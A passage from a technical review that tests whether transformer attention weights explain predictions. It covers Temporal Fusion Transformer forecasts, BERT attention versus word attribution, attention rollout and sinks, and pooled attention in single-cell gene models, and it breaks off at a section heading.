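$$\mathrm{dist}(t)=\frac{1}{\tau_{\max}}\sum_{\tau=1}^{\tau_{\max}}\kappa\left(\bar\alpha(\tau),\alpha(t,\tau)\right).$$

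Suppose the average map is uniform over four time steps, with 0.25 on each. For a map of (0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20), the overlap is

$$\sqrt{0.25\times 0.40}+3\sqrt{0.25\times 0.20}=0.316+0.671=0.987,$$

and the distance is $\sqrt{0.013}=0.11$. For a map of (0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05), the overlap falls to 0.796 and the distance rises to 0.45. Lim and colleagues call a period significant when the score exceeds 0.3, so they would flag the second map and pass the first.

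To see how unusual a map at a distance of 0.3 is, suppose the average is uniform and a map spreads its weight evenly over a fraction $f$ of the steps, giving the rest none. Their overlap is $\sqrt f$, and the distance reaches 0.3 when $f$ is 0.83. For the volatility model, which reads 252 trading days, that means giving no weight to about 43 of them.

Averaging over horizons can hide a deviation at one of them. If one of five horizons has a distance of 0.45 and the other four have 0.11, the score is 0.18. The formula also ignores the order of time steps, so moving a peak by one hour changes the score as much as moving it by three days, provided the average map has the same value at both positions.

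### Crisis years in the S&P 500

Lim and colleagues applied the score to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, for 2001 to 2015. The score peaked around periods of high volatility, including the 2008 financial crisis. Arik and Pfister show that the model spread its attention evenly over the past year in 2004 and 2005, when the market was calm. In 2008 and 2009, it concentrated on days when volatility changed sharply.

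A reader who saw only the flat average for the volatility data would think that the model always smooths over the whole year, which describes the calm period fairly well but the crisis poorly. In the earlier cases, such a gap between summary and map was a problem to explain away. Here it is useful because it can be used to find the dates on which the general account of the model stops applying.

*Nonlinear Dynamic Factor Analysis With a Transformer Network* (2026) reads attention in a similar way. Before Covid, the attention in its model of the economy was steady and mostly on past production and income. During the recession, it shifted from production towards income. As with the S&P 500, the evidence is a plot that changes around an already known crisis.

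The S&P score arguably adds little, since volatility is already an input to the model and anyone looking for volatile periods can check it directly. The flagged map is more useful because it shows which days received the extra weight.

The analysis is also retrospective. It covers the years on which Lim and colleagues trained the model, and the average for 2001 to 2015 includes the seven years after 2008. A bank using the score during the crisis could only have compared each new map with an average of earlier ones.

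### How the average and the threshold shape the result

Lim and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.3 by hand and give no rate of false alarms or missed events. The average also includes the unusual periods that the score should detect. Suppose that ordinary maps are uniform over four steps and unusual ones are (0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05). If 10 percent of the maps are unusual, the average becomes (0.31, 0.23, 0.23, 0.23), and an unusual map has a distance of 0.41 from it. If 40 percent are unusual, the average becomes (0.49, 0.17, 0.17, 0.17), and the distance drops to 0.28. The ordinary maps are then at 0.18, so the score flags nothing. A long crisis can therefore shift the average enough to go undetected. The effect is weaker when the unusual maps peak at different lags, because their peaks then largely even out in the average. Computing the average from a period known to be calm would avoid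 the problem, but that period would also have to be chosen by hand.

### Whether the forecast depends on the map

A shifted attention map is not proof that the shift changed the forecast. Attention weights multiply the contents of the time steps, so if the contents are all the same, the spread of the weights does not affect the weighted sum. Suppose one map over four days is uniform and another is (0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05). The distance between them is 0.45 whatever the volatility values are. If volatility is 1 on all four days, both maps give a weighted sum of 1. If the first day's volatility is 5 instead, the uniform map gives 2.0 and the other gives 4.4.

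The best evidence that attention matters in the TFT comes from an ablation. Lim and colleagues replaced the attention weights with a matrix that the model learns once and uses for every input. In such a model every map equals the average and the score is always zero, so the test roughly measures how much departures from a common pattern improve the forecast. Attention and the LSTM were the most important components. Altering either one raised the error of the 90th-percentile forecast by more than 6 percent on average, and by more than 20 percent on some datasets. However, the paper identifies electricity as the dataset where attention matters more, and lists volatility among those where the LSTM is critical. The S&P 500 maps come from the volatility dataset, so the case for attention is less clear there.

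Other forecasting transformers fail the same test. In *Why Attention Fails*, Liang, Zhu and Sun (2025) made this replacement in PatchTST, which splits a series into short segments, and in iTransformer, which treats each variable as one unit. They also tried equal weights and no attention at all. On most datasets the error hardly changed, and on some it fell. Even in trained models, mixing the attention weights with noise or equal weights did little harm, while doing the same to the feed-forward layers did a lot. For these models, we could learn almost nothing about a forecast from a large distance between its attention map and the average map.

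The ablation compares two separately trained models across whole datasets. Testing whether a flagged forecast depended on the days its map highlights requires intervening on that forecast. *Modalities Should Talk to Each Other* (2026) describes a suitable procedure for influenza forecasts, which masks the three most attended of the 36 past weeks, then three random weeks, then the three least attended, and compares the changes in error. *CVTA* instead erases attention weights, as Serrano and Smith did, which leaves the input intact. Either procedure would work on the TFT's maps from 2008. If masking the days of sharp change moved the forecast much more than masking random days, the shift in attention would have mattered.

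### Holidays in a university building

Nicola and colleagues applied the same distance to their building in Palermo. They computed it for every forecast that starts at midnight between July 2022 and June 2023, and set the threshold at the 85th percentile, which was 0.51. Judged by eye, the days above the threshold largely overlap with the summer break, the winter break, two exam periods and national holidays.

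The paper does not count how many flagged days fall within the two breaks and two exam periods. A threshold at the 85th percentile flags 15 percent of days however uneventful the year, which is about 54 of the 358 days with forecasts. The breaks and exam periods cover 75 days, so at least 21 of those days must have stayed below the threshold. Those 75 days make up 21 percent of the year, so about 21 percent of the flagged days would fall within them by chance. If most of the flagged days fall within them, as the plot suggests, the score does pick out unusual periods, though it misses a good part of them.

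The highest score belongs to a forecast made just after Christmas. Nearly all its attention is on a few busy hours on 22, 23 and 28 December, and almost none is on the quiet hours of that week. The model receives the month and day of the week for the hours it forecasts, but no information about holidays. If Easter Monday follows an ordinary week, its attention map will look like that of an ordinary Monday, so the score cannot flag it in advance. The holiday can attract attention only once it is part of the past week. The score is therefore more likely to flag forecasts made after an unusual day than the forecast for the day itself.

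### Whether unusual maps come with larger errors

The distance would be most useful to someone who relies on the forecasts if it warned of bad ones. Nicola and colleagues report errors on holidays but don't relate them to the distance. The model did worse than usual on Epiphany and Easter Monday in every year, but well on Easter Sunday, when the building is as empty as on any other Sunday. Telling the model which days are holidays cut the number of holidays with worse forecasts than usual from 32 to 15 out of 52. They also found a more direct warning sign in the gap between the predicted percentiles, which was wide on the first day of the week that began on 2 January 2023 and narrowed from the second day on. The TFT already produces these percentiles, so any test of the distance should check whether it adds something to them.

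*When Attention Does Not Explain the Peak* (Akamatsu and Yamanaka, 2026) comes closest to a test of errors, though it examines a different model and a different kind of disagreement. The model forecasts electricity demand in Panama. It turns the past week into an image and then distributes attention over the next 24 hours, each described by its weather and calendar data. Over 31 days in January 2019, the forecast put the daily peak at exactly the right hour 52 percent of the time. The hour with the most attention was never the peak hour and missed it by a median of five hours.

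They then checked whether the forecast's timing was worse on days when the most attended hour was further from the predicted peak, and found no significant relationship (rank correlation 0.08, p = 0.65). This doesn't support using that gap as a warning of timing errors, but the data were unlikely to reveal a moderate link. About half of the days had no timing error to predict, and individual maps had a mean correlation of 0.83 with the average map, so few can have been very unusual.

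Retraining changed the attention maps more than the forecasts. On the 30 days available for all three training runs, the forecast's median timing error was zero in every run, while the most attended hour's median timing error was 4.5, 6.0 and 1.0 hours.

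## BERT: what a head attends to on average and which words reach it

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has twelve attention layers with twelve heads each, while the Temporal Fusion Transformer has only one attention layer. This depth adds another reason for explanations to disagree. A head in the first layer spreads its weight over vectors that each stand for one word, but in every later layer the vectors have already been mixed by earlier layers. A large weight on the position of "film" in layer 8 may therefore bring in very little information from the word "film".

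BERT splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It also adds a start token at the beginning and a separator token after each passage, neither of which has any content of its own.

### Average attention over a thousand passages

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) averaged each head's attention over 1,000 pieces of Wikipedia text, most of them 128 tokens long. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the two separator tokens, which would have received about 1/64 under equal weights. Early heads favoured the start token, and the deepest ones favoured full stops and commas. A few heads attended mostly by position, with four putting over half their attention on the previous token and five putting over half on the next one.

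Maps of single sentences show behaviour that these averages hide. In head 10 of layer 8, the direct object of a verb gives more weight to its verb than to any other word 86.8 percent of the time. A rule that always picks the word two places to the left is right 40.0 percent of the time. The 86.8 percent slightly overstates the head's accuracy, because Clark and colleagues ignored the start token and separators when they picked the most attended word, and they selected the best head for each grammatical relation. In the same head, words that are not nouns give most of their weight to a separator. Few words in a text are direct objects, so an average over all words shows mostly attention to separators and very little to verbs.

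Clark and colleagues suspected that a head attends to the separator when its usual function does not apply. If separators instead collected information about the whole passage for other heads to read, they should attend broadly to the passage, but over 90 percent of their attention went to separators. The researchers also measured how much a small change in each attention weight would change the model's error at guessing hidden words. From layer 5 on, changing the weight on a separator had very little effect.

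Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, reached a similar result by algebra. A head's output is a weighted sum, and different weights can give the same sum. If three tokens contribute the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give 2. BERT's heads add up vectors with 64 entries, so in texts longer than about 64 tokens, some other set of weights always gives exactly the same output. Brunner and colleagues removed the part of the weights that has no effect on the output and called the rest effective attention. When they averaged effective attention over the same kind of Wikipedia text, the peak on the separators disappeared.

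### How much of a word is left in its own vector

The same paper measured the mixing. For any vector $y$ inside the model, the share of input word $i$ is

$$c_i(y)=\frac{\lVert \partial y/\partial x_i\rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial y/\partial x_k\rVert},$$

where $x_i$ is the word's vector at the very start. The numerator measures how strongly $y$ responds to a small change in word $i$, and the denominator makes the shares sum to 1. Brunner and colleagues call this Hidden Token Attribution.

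Across 408 sentence pairs, a word's median share of the vector at its own position was 30.6 percent after the first layer, 14.4 percent after the sixth and 10.7 percent after the last. The word usually remained the largest single contributor, but in the last two layers another word contributed more at 30 percent of positions.

Even so, a linear mapping could recover the original word from 93 percent of the final vectors. The two findings are compatible because a vector can retain enough of a word to identify it while most of its content comes from elsewhere. An attention map labelled with words therefore shows correctly which positions a head attends to, but in the deeper layers it is at best a rough guide to which words supply the information.

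### From a head's output back to the words

Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020) applied this attribution to single heads in *Telling BERT's Full Story*. They took 1,800 examples from MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, and used only texts of at most 64 tokens to avoid the problem of interchangeable weights. For every head and every token, they computed one set of shares that traces the head's output to the vectors entering its layer and another that traces it back to the input words.

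The first set closely matched the attention weights. The mean correlation was above 0.7 in all but two of the 144 heads, and above 0.85 in 90 percent of them. Pascual and colleagues take this as validation of the attribution method. However, much of the match is built into the formula. If a head's output is $o=\sum_i a_i W_V e_i$, with attention weights $a_i$ and incoming vectors $e_i$, then

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial e_i}=a_i W_V+\text{(the effect of } e_i \text{ on the weights)}.$$

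The matrix $W_V$ is the same at every position, so the size of the first term is the attention weight times a constant. The high correlations show that the second term rarely matters much.

Tracing the output back to the words gave shares that differed from the attention weights. By about the fourth layer, the correlation between the two was below 0.5 for most heads. In the last four layers, the median correlation across heads was below 0.25.

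The researchers also averaged both measures over all tokens, grouped by distance from the attending token. Attention goes mostly to earlier positions in the early layers and shifts to later positions in the later layers. The shares of the input words shift much less and are far more uniform, especially after layer 4. By then, the vectors at later positions already contain much information from earlier words, so a head that attends to later positions also receives information from earlier words. The averaging was the same for both measures, so it cannot explain the difference between them.

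Pascual and colleagues compare the shift in attention from earlier to later positions with the way people read, and they also found this shift in the German and Arabic versions of BERT. Special tokens may explain it instead. The start token comes before every other token and the final separator comes after, and Clark and colleagues found that early heads favour the start token while middle heads favour separators. If the pooled figures include these tokens, attention would move from "past" to "future" even if the weights on ordinary words showed no trend. Repeating the analysis without special tokens and punctuation would show whether the shift depends on them.

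The mismatch also appears in single examples. Some heads' maps show a vertical stripe because every token attends to the separators or the start token, while others show a diagonal because tokens attend to their neighbours. When attention is traced back to the input words, these patterns largely fade into a broad spread with somewhat more weight near the diagonal. The only pattern that clearly survives is tokens attending within their own sentence of the pair, and it does so only up to layer 4.

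Pascual and colleagues conclude from the faded stripes that separators store general context and that heads attend to them to retrieve it. This seems to contradict Clark and colleagues, but the attribution can't show which account is right, because its shares always sum to 1. A head whose output responds to three words with strengths of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 gets the same shares as one with strengths of 2, 1 and 1. A separator could therefore contain a little of every word and still add almost nothing to the result. Changing its attention weight has little effect, which suggests that this is usually the case.

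### Two meanings of "local" and "global"

In Pascual and colleagues' title, "local" attention means what happens within one layer, and "global" aggregation means what reaches a head from the whole input. Neither word refers to the number of texts. A histogram pooled over 63,456 tokens is "local" in their sense if it shows attention within a layer, although it is a global explanation in the sense of describing behaviour over a dataset. The two distinctions are independent and give four kinds of result:

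| | One text | Many texts |
|---|---|---|
| **Within one layer** | A head's attention map for one sentence | A head's average weight on separators |
| **Back to the input words** | The share of each word in a head's output for one sentence | The median share of a word in its own final vector, 10.7 percent |

Comparing two cells in the same row tests the effect of averaging, and comparing two in the same column tests the effect of mixing. Anyone who compares an average attention map with a word-level attribution for one sentence changes both factors at once and cannot tell which one caused a disagreement.

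All four cells also describe only what enters a head or a vector, not what the rest of the model does with it, so none of them explains a prediction.

### Attention rollout, step by step

Attention rollout is a cheaper way to get from the top row to the bottom one. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed multiplying the attention weights of successive layers. Each layer of a transformer adds its attention output to the vector it received, so part of every vector passes through unchanged. Rollout assumes that this part is exactly half:

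$$\hat A^{(l)}=\tfrac12 A^{(l)}+\tfrac12 I, \qquad R=\hat A^{(2)}\hat A^{(1)} .$$

Here $A^{(l)}$ contains the attention weights of layer $l$ averaged over heads, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $R$ is the result for two layers. Each further layer adds a factor to the product.

One task in the paper is to predict whether the verb after "the key to the cabinets" will be singular or plural. In this invented three-token version, the model bases its prediction on the start token after layer 2. In layer 1, the start token and "key" each attend only to themselves. The other weights are as follows.

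| Attending token | Start | key | cabinets |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cabinets", layer 1, attention | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| "cabinets", layer 1, after halving | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Start token, layer 2, attention | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Start token, layer 2, after halving | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The map for layer 2 puts 0.8 on "cabinets", the wrong noun, but the vector at that position already contains a lot of "key". To find how much of a word reaches the start token, we multiply the weights along each path and add up the products, as *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) does for a similar case. The word "key" has a direct path with weight $0.1\times1=0.10$ and a path through "cabinets" with weight $0.4\times0.4=0.16$, for a total of 0.26. The word "cabinets" contributes $0.4\times0.6=0.24$, and the start token itself contributes 0.50. Rollout therefore ranks "key" slightly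 above "cabinets", although the attention map ranks it far below.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model trained for this task. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" symbol and measured the effect on the probability of the correct answer. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these effects was 0.29 for plain attention and 0.71 for rollout. Plain attention in the first layer, before any mixing, reached 0.69, which supports the idea that mixing is the main problem. Neither method did well on a DistilBERT model that classified the sentiment of sentences, where the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for plain attention and 0.13 for rollout.

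### Comparing rollout with leaving one word out

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) repeats the comparison on BERT. The researchers trained the model to judge sentiment in single sentences (SST) and whole film reviews (IMDB), then masked each token in turn and recorded the change in the model's score.

They also tested two forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the inputs, working backward layer by layer. At each attention step, AttnLRP assigns half of the score to the attention weights and half to the value vectors. CP-LRP treats the weights as fixed and assigns the whole score to the value vectors. The second pair of columns below comes from another test, which removes tokens cumulatively, once starting with the least important and once starting with the most important, and compares the damage.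 Higher numbers are better.

| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Removal, SST | Removal, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leaving one out | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

Rollout scores barely correlate with the effect of removing a word. You et al. point out that rollout follows only the attention weights and ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward layers. Rollout scores are also never negative, while removing a word can raise or lower the model's score, so the match could not have been very close. The task matters too, because whether a verb is singular or plural depends mainly on one noun, whereas the sentiment of a review can depend on many words.

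Leaving one word out is not a perfect reference either. On IMDB, the ranking it produces scored less than half as well as CP-LRP's when the researchers removed many tokens. A long review often repeats its point, as in the documents Serrano and Smith tested, so removing any one statement changes little. The low correlations on IMDB may therefore partly reflect the weakness of the reference. But rollout also did worse than both forms of LRP on the removal test.

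LRP has a flaw too. Its variant AttnLRP can explain the same function differently depending on the order of the calculation, as You and colleagues show with the product $2\times3\times4=24$. AttnLRP halves the score at each multiplication, so 2, 3 and 4 receive scores of 6, 6 and 12 if the network computes $(2\times3)\times4$, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes $2\times(3\times4)$. In both cases, setting any one of the three numbers to zero lowers the result by 24.

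### Attention sinks

The separators in BERT were an early example of an attention sink, a token that receives a large weight whatever the text is about. In current language models, the sink is usually the first token. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the name in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They averaged the attention of Llama-2-7B over 256 short sentences and found that the first token dominated in every head above the bottom two layers.

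To test whether the meaning of the opening words mattered, the researchers ran Llama-2-13B on a whole book with access to only about 1,000 tokens at a time. With only the most recent tokens, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, was 5,158. Perplexity was 5.40 when the model also kept the book's first four tokens, and 5.60 when the researchers replaced those four with line breaks. A deletion test would therefore suggest that the first tokens are vital, while a replacement test would suggest that the model needs some tokens in those positions but that their content is almost irrelevant.

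Xiao and colleagues trace this to the softmax. A head's weights must sum to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant to it, so the head has to put weight on irrelevant tokens. In models that read from left to right, the first token is the only one that every other token can attend to. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) supports this account. In models of up to 1 billion parameters, sinks did not form when the weights no longer had to sum to 1. Adding a separate sink to absorb the unneeded weight is less effective. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), an extra learned sink absorbed much of the weight in some heads, but the first token remained a sink in others.

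Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks are useful because they limit mixing. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors without the start token. Larger models, which have more layers where mixing can happen, also have more sinks. In Llama 3.1, 46 percent of heads in the model with 8 billion parameters put at least 0.8 of their attention on the first token, compared with 78 percent in the model with 405 billion.

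In one head of Gemma 7B, an attention sink dominates the average attention weights, so the average mostly reflects positions where the head does almost nothing. The head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start token. If 2 of every 100 tokens follow an apostrophe and give it a weight of 0.9 and the start token 0.1, while the other 98 give the start token 0.95, the average weight is 0.93 on the start token and 0.02 on apostrophes. Yet the start token's value vector is the shortest that Barbero and colleagues measured in this head, and the apostrophe's is the longest. If their lengths were 0.1 and 5, the start token would add a vector of length 0.095 at an ordinary position, and an apostrophe would add one of length 4.5 at the position after it.

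Sinks also survive averaging better than content words do, because the first token is in the same place in every text.

Rollout compounds attention on the first token across layers. If every layer of a left-to-right model puts 0.8 of its attention on the first token, rollout halves this to 0.4, so each layer leaves the other tokens with 0.6 of their remaining weight. After 12 layers, they share $0.6^{12}$, or 0.2 percent, of the total. Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout favours early tokens in such models and would need a correction.

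*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink by the mismatch between a large attention weight and a small contribution. High attention is therefore not enough to identify a sink, because the weights alone don't show the contribution. Some sinks may also do more than absorb surplus attention. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites a recent analysis reporting that the first token encodes information about the whole input that shapes the model's output. There is a similar disagreement over BERT's separators.

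### Subtracting the average map

The vision-and-language study *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* used two corrections for attention sinks. In the language model, the researchers set the attention to the start token to zero and rescaled the other weights to sum to 1. This is simple, but it can inflate small weights. For example, (0.20, 0.60, 0.20) and (0.98, 0.015, 0.005), with the start token first, both become (0, 0.75, 0.25). A layer that put nearly all its attention on the start token then counts as much as one that put most of it on the content.

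For the image encoder, where the sinks were patches of the picture, the researchers subtracted the mean map. If $A^{(n)}_l$ is the map of picture $n$ in layer $l$, averaged over heads, and $\bar A_l$ is its mean over the dataset, the corrected map is

$$\tilde A^{(n)}_l=\max\left(0,\;A^{(n)}_l-\bar A_l\right).$$

They used only the 640 by 640 pixel pictures, which made up 86 percent of the dataset, so that each grid position meant the same thing in every picture. Positions in text rarely have such a fixed meaning, so the correction would suit a sink at the first position better than ordinary words.

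The constant part that the formula removes can include inputs that matter. For example, a model that sorts customer emails, all with the same layout, might rely on the subject line every time.

| | Start token | Subject line | "refund" | "thanks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average map | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Map for one email | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| After subtraction | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0 |

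The corrected map removes the sink, as intended, but it also removes the subject line. Both the subject line and the start token get zero, even if deleting the subject line would change the prediction for every email. The low weight on "thanks" is unusual for this model and might be informative, but the corrected map no longer shows it.

In the pictures, an object that was always in the centre and received the most attention would disappear in the same way. To tell a sink from an input that the prediction always depends on, one has to change the content at that position and see whether the prediction changes.

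## Single-cell models: pooling attention over thousands of cells

Banks and hospitals want attention to explain a prediction, but biologists often want the attention summary itself. If a model trained on millions of cells regularly attends to one gene when processing another, they take this as a clue that one regulates the other.

A gene is expressed when the cell copies it into RNA. Some genes code for transcription factors, proteins that raise or lower the expression of other genes. A gene regulatory network is a map of which transcription factors control which genes. Experiments have established only part of this map. According to the review *Advancing bioinformatics with language models*, researchers use the attention weights of the models Geneformer and scGPT to infer regulatory relationships.

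### A cell as a list of genes

Single-cell sequencing counts the RNA copies of each gene in individual cells. The genes in a cell have no natural order, so Geneformer and scGPT turn the counts into tokens in different ways. Geneformer lists a cell's genes by expression, so a gene's position in the list represents its expression level. scGPT combines the gene's identity and its measured expression in each token. In both models, every gene can attend to every other gene in the cell.

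The 2,000 cells in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) had 2,028 genes each on average, so one attention head produces about four million weights per cell. The larger version of Geneformer has 324 heads. Researchers reduce these weights to one score per ordered pair of genes by combining heads and averaging over cells.

A gene, like an activity in a business process, has the same name throughout the data, but its function may differ between cells. A transcription factor might control a target gene in immune cells but have no effect on it in neurons. Averaging attention over both cell types would then obscure both patterns, as in the parcel example.

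*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examined such networks in 37 analyses with 153 statistical tests, using data from four cell types. Its main tests checked whether pooled attention recovers known regulatory links listed in the TRRUST database, and whether it predicts which genes change when experimenters suppress or activate one gene.

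### Why more cells gave worse networks

In Kendiukhov's tests of scGPT on kidney cells, averaging attention over more cells usually made the inferred gene networks agree less with TRRUST, although averaging should reduce noise. The tests used three model sizes, three random seeds and samples of 200, 1,000 and 3,000 cells. For each gene, the network kept the 100 targets with the highest attention scores. The F1 score against TRRUST fell in all nine runs from 200 to 1,000 cells, and in seven of the nine from 1,000 to 3,000. Networks from different seeds also became less alike as the number of cells increased.

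All the F1 scores were tiny, at about 0.0001. The data contained 1,930 genes, which make about 3.7 million ordered pairs, and TRRUST lists only 51 of them. A network with 100 targets per gene has about 193,000 links, so even one that included all 51 listed pairs would have an F1 of only 0.0005. The observed scores correspond to roughly ten correct links, and the scores declined because a few of those links were lost.

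The ranking of all pairs improved with more cells, with AUROC (the same measure as the AUC in the hospital studies) rising from 0.86 to 0.93. The two results are compatible because, even at an AUROC of 0.93, a listed link ranks below about 7 percent of the other pairs on average. That is some 250,000 pairs, more than the network can hold. The failure is therefore at the top of the ranking, which contains the pairs a biologist would test in the laboratory.

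Kendiukhov's explanation is that larger samples contain more cell types. If a link is active in only $n_1$ of $N$ cells, where its score is $\rho_1$, the pooled score is roughly

$$\rho_{\text{pool}} \approx \frac{n_1}{N}\,\rho_1 .$$

The rare fraud alert ranked low for the same reason. The number of cell types in a sample correlated strongly with lower F1 (−0.76), but samples with more cell types also tended to have more cells.

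To separate the effects of sample size and cell-type diversity, Kendiukhov used correlations between genes instead of attention. AUROC stayed level as the sample grew with a fixed mixture of cell types, and rose as the mixture became more diverse with a fixed sample size. Kendiukhov concludes that the failure is specific to attention. But this comparison changed the evaluation measure as well as the scores, and attention's AUROC had also improved with more cells.

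### Scoring links within groups of similar cells

Kendiukhov's remedy, Cell-State Stratified Interpretability (CSSI), divides the cells into groups before scoring the links:

1. It takes the model's internal vector for each cell and connects the cell to those with the most similar vectors.
2. It applies the Leiden algorithm, which finds densely connected clusters, to divide the cells into groups. Five to seven groups worked best.
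3. Within each group $k$, it computes a score $s_k(i,j)$ for factor $i$ and target $j$.
4. It combines the group scores, usually by taking the maximum, $\max_k s_k(i,j)$, or the mean.

In an invented example with three groups of equal size, the choice in the last step decides which link ranks first:

| Link | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong in one cell type | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
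| Weak in all three | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If the scores are average attention weights, the mean over equal-sized groups is the same as the pooled average, so grouping changes nothing. Taking the maximum over groups preserves a link that is strong in one cell type, but it can also promote a false link that scores high in one small group by chance. Kendiukhov tested for this by shuffling the group labels, and the maximum then did worse than pooling. The method's benefit therefore depends on meaningful groups and doesn't come merely from having several chances at a high score.

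Step 3 does not define the score. The paper's methods section specifies a rank correlation for each pair of genes, so much of the evidence for CSSI probably comes from correlations rather than attention weights. One test does apply CSSI to Geneformer's attention.

### How large the improvement is

The paper reports that CSSI improves the recovery of TRRUST links by a factor of up to 1.85, compared with pooling all cells without groups. The main text attributes this figure to brain data. In the supplement, however, 1.85 is the result for simulated cells whose true groups were known in advance. The other results are smaller:

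| Data | Measure | Pooled | Grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 simulated cells in 6 states | F1 | 0.486 | 0.900 |
| 200 cells, realistic mix of 15 immune types | F1 | 0.405 | 0.655 |
| 3,000 blood cells of 8 types | Known links found | 19 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| Geneformer attention, layer 8, 497 brain cells | AUROC | 0.529 | 0.590 |
| Geneformer attention, layer 13, same cells | AUROC | 0.694 | 0.694 |

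With the realistic immune mix, pooling improved as cells were added, and at 5,000 cells both methods had an F1 of 0.750. Dilution therefore depends on how the mixture changes, not only on the number of cells.

Layer 8 had the largest gain of Geneformer's 18 layers. The average gain was about 0.015, even though Kendiukhov chose for each layer the best of several ways to combine the groups. The layers that recovered TRRUST links best gained almost nothing. Pooling over layers reduced performance more than pooling over cells did. Attention pooled from all layers had an AUROC of 0.543, while layer 13 alone had 0.694 without any grouping.

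In a separate analysis of K562 cells, a leukaemia line, the first layer best matched known physical contacts between proteins (AUROC 0.64). A late layer best matched TRRUST (0.75, against 0.65 for plain correlation). Averaging over layers mixes these two kinds of relationship.

### Predicting the effect of suppressing a gene

A network that agrees with a database may not be useful for predicting experiments, so Kendiukhov used a dataset of more than 640,000 K562 cells in which experimenters had suppressed one gene at a time. For each suppressed gene, the test ranks the other genes by the strength of their link to it and checks whether the genes whose expression changed rank highest.

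Geneformer's attention in layer 13 had an AUROC of 0.704, and simple correlation had 0.703. Three properties of single genes had higher AUROCs, from 0.81 to 0.88: average expression, variance, and the share of cells in which sequencing detects no RNA from the gene.

A gene's variance is the same whichever gene the experimenters suppress, so the baseline gives essentially the same ranking every time. It uses no information about which genes regulate which others. It works because some genes change detectably after almost any intervention.

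The three single-gene properties together reached 0.895 on 559,720 pairs of a suppressed gene and a possible target, and adding attention changed this by −0.0004. In RPE1, a retinal cell line, attention scored higher than correlation (0.747 against 0.658), but the single-gene properties reached 0.942 and adding attention raised this by only 0.0001. Attention apparently reflected which genes tend to change, which made it look informative about links between genes.

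The journal version, Kendiukhov's *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* (2026), separates the two questions more clearly than the preprint did and adds a control on simulated data with known links. Adding link scores in this control raised AUROC by 0.45 to 0.52, so the procedure can detect regulatory information. The control was easier than the real task because the simulation removed differences in variance between genes, and the strong baseline depended on those differences. But the real dataset was large enough that it would probably have revealed a useful contribution from attention if there were one.

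*Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* also supports the result. It found that a foundation model with attention between genes predicted expression after a genetic perturbation no better than simpler models without such attention.

### Switching off the "regulatory" heads

Kendiukhov then ranked Geneformer's heads by how well each recovered TRRUST links and switched off the best ones. The AUROC for suppressed genes was still 0.704 without the top 10 heads and 0.701 without the top 50, neither a significant change. Switching off 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, and Kendiukhov concludes that the regulatory heads matter less than random ones. That conclusion is too strong, because switching off 50 random heads had no significant effect.

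This AUROC measures how well the remaining attention weights rank genes, not how well Geneformer predicts expression. Switching off every head in layer 14 left it exactly at the baseline, as did disabling the feed-forward step in layers 13 to 15. If the weights came from layer 13, the main layer for this comparison, neither intervention could have changed the AUROC, because both act after the model has computed those weights.

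When Kendiukhov replaced the attention of Geneformer's top-ranked heads with equal weights, the model's output scores shifted 23 times as much as they did for the same number of random heads. The top-ranked heads evidently affect what the model computes, but the tests provide no evidence that these heads carry special information about the effects of suppressing a gene.

The journal version repeats the test in scGPT, this time measuring recovery of TRRUST links. Removing the top 20 heads lowered AUROC by 0.04 to 0.10, depending on the tissue, and removing 20 random heads lowered it by 0.06 to 0.08. Removing the heads that looked regulatory did not consistently cause a larger loss than removing random ones.

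Researchers group cells after the model has run, so grouping cannot show what drives the model. Each cell's attention weights and predictions stay the same whether a researcher averages over all cells or takes the maximum over six groups. Better grouping can make the summary describe regulation in each cell type more accurately, but it cannot give the weights more influence on a prediction. Kendiukhov also found that even grouped attention scores predict perturbations less well than single-gene properties do.

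### Starting from the prediction instead

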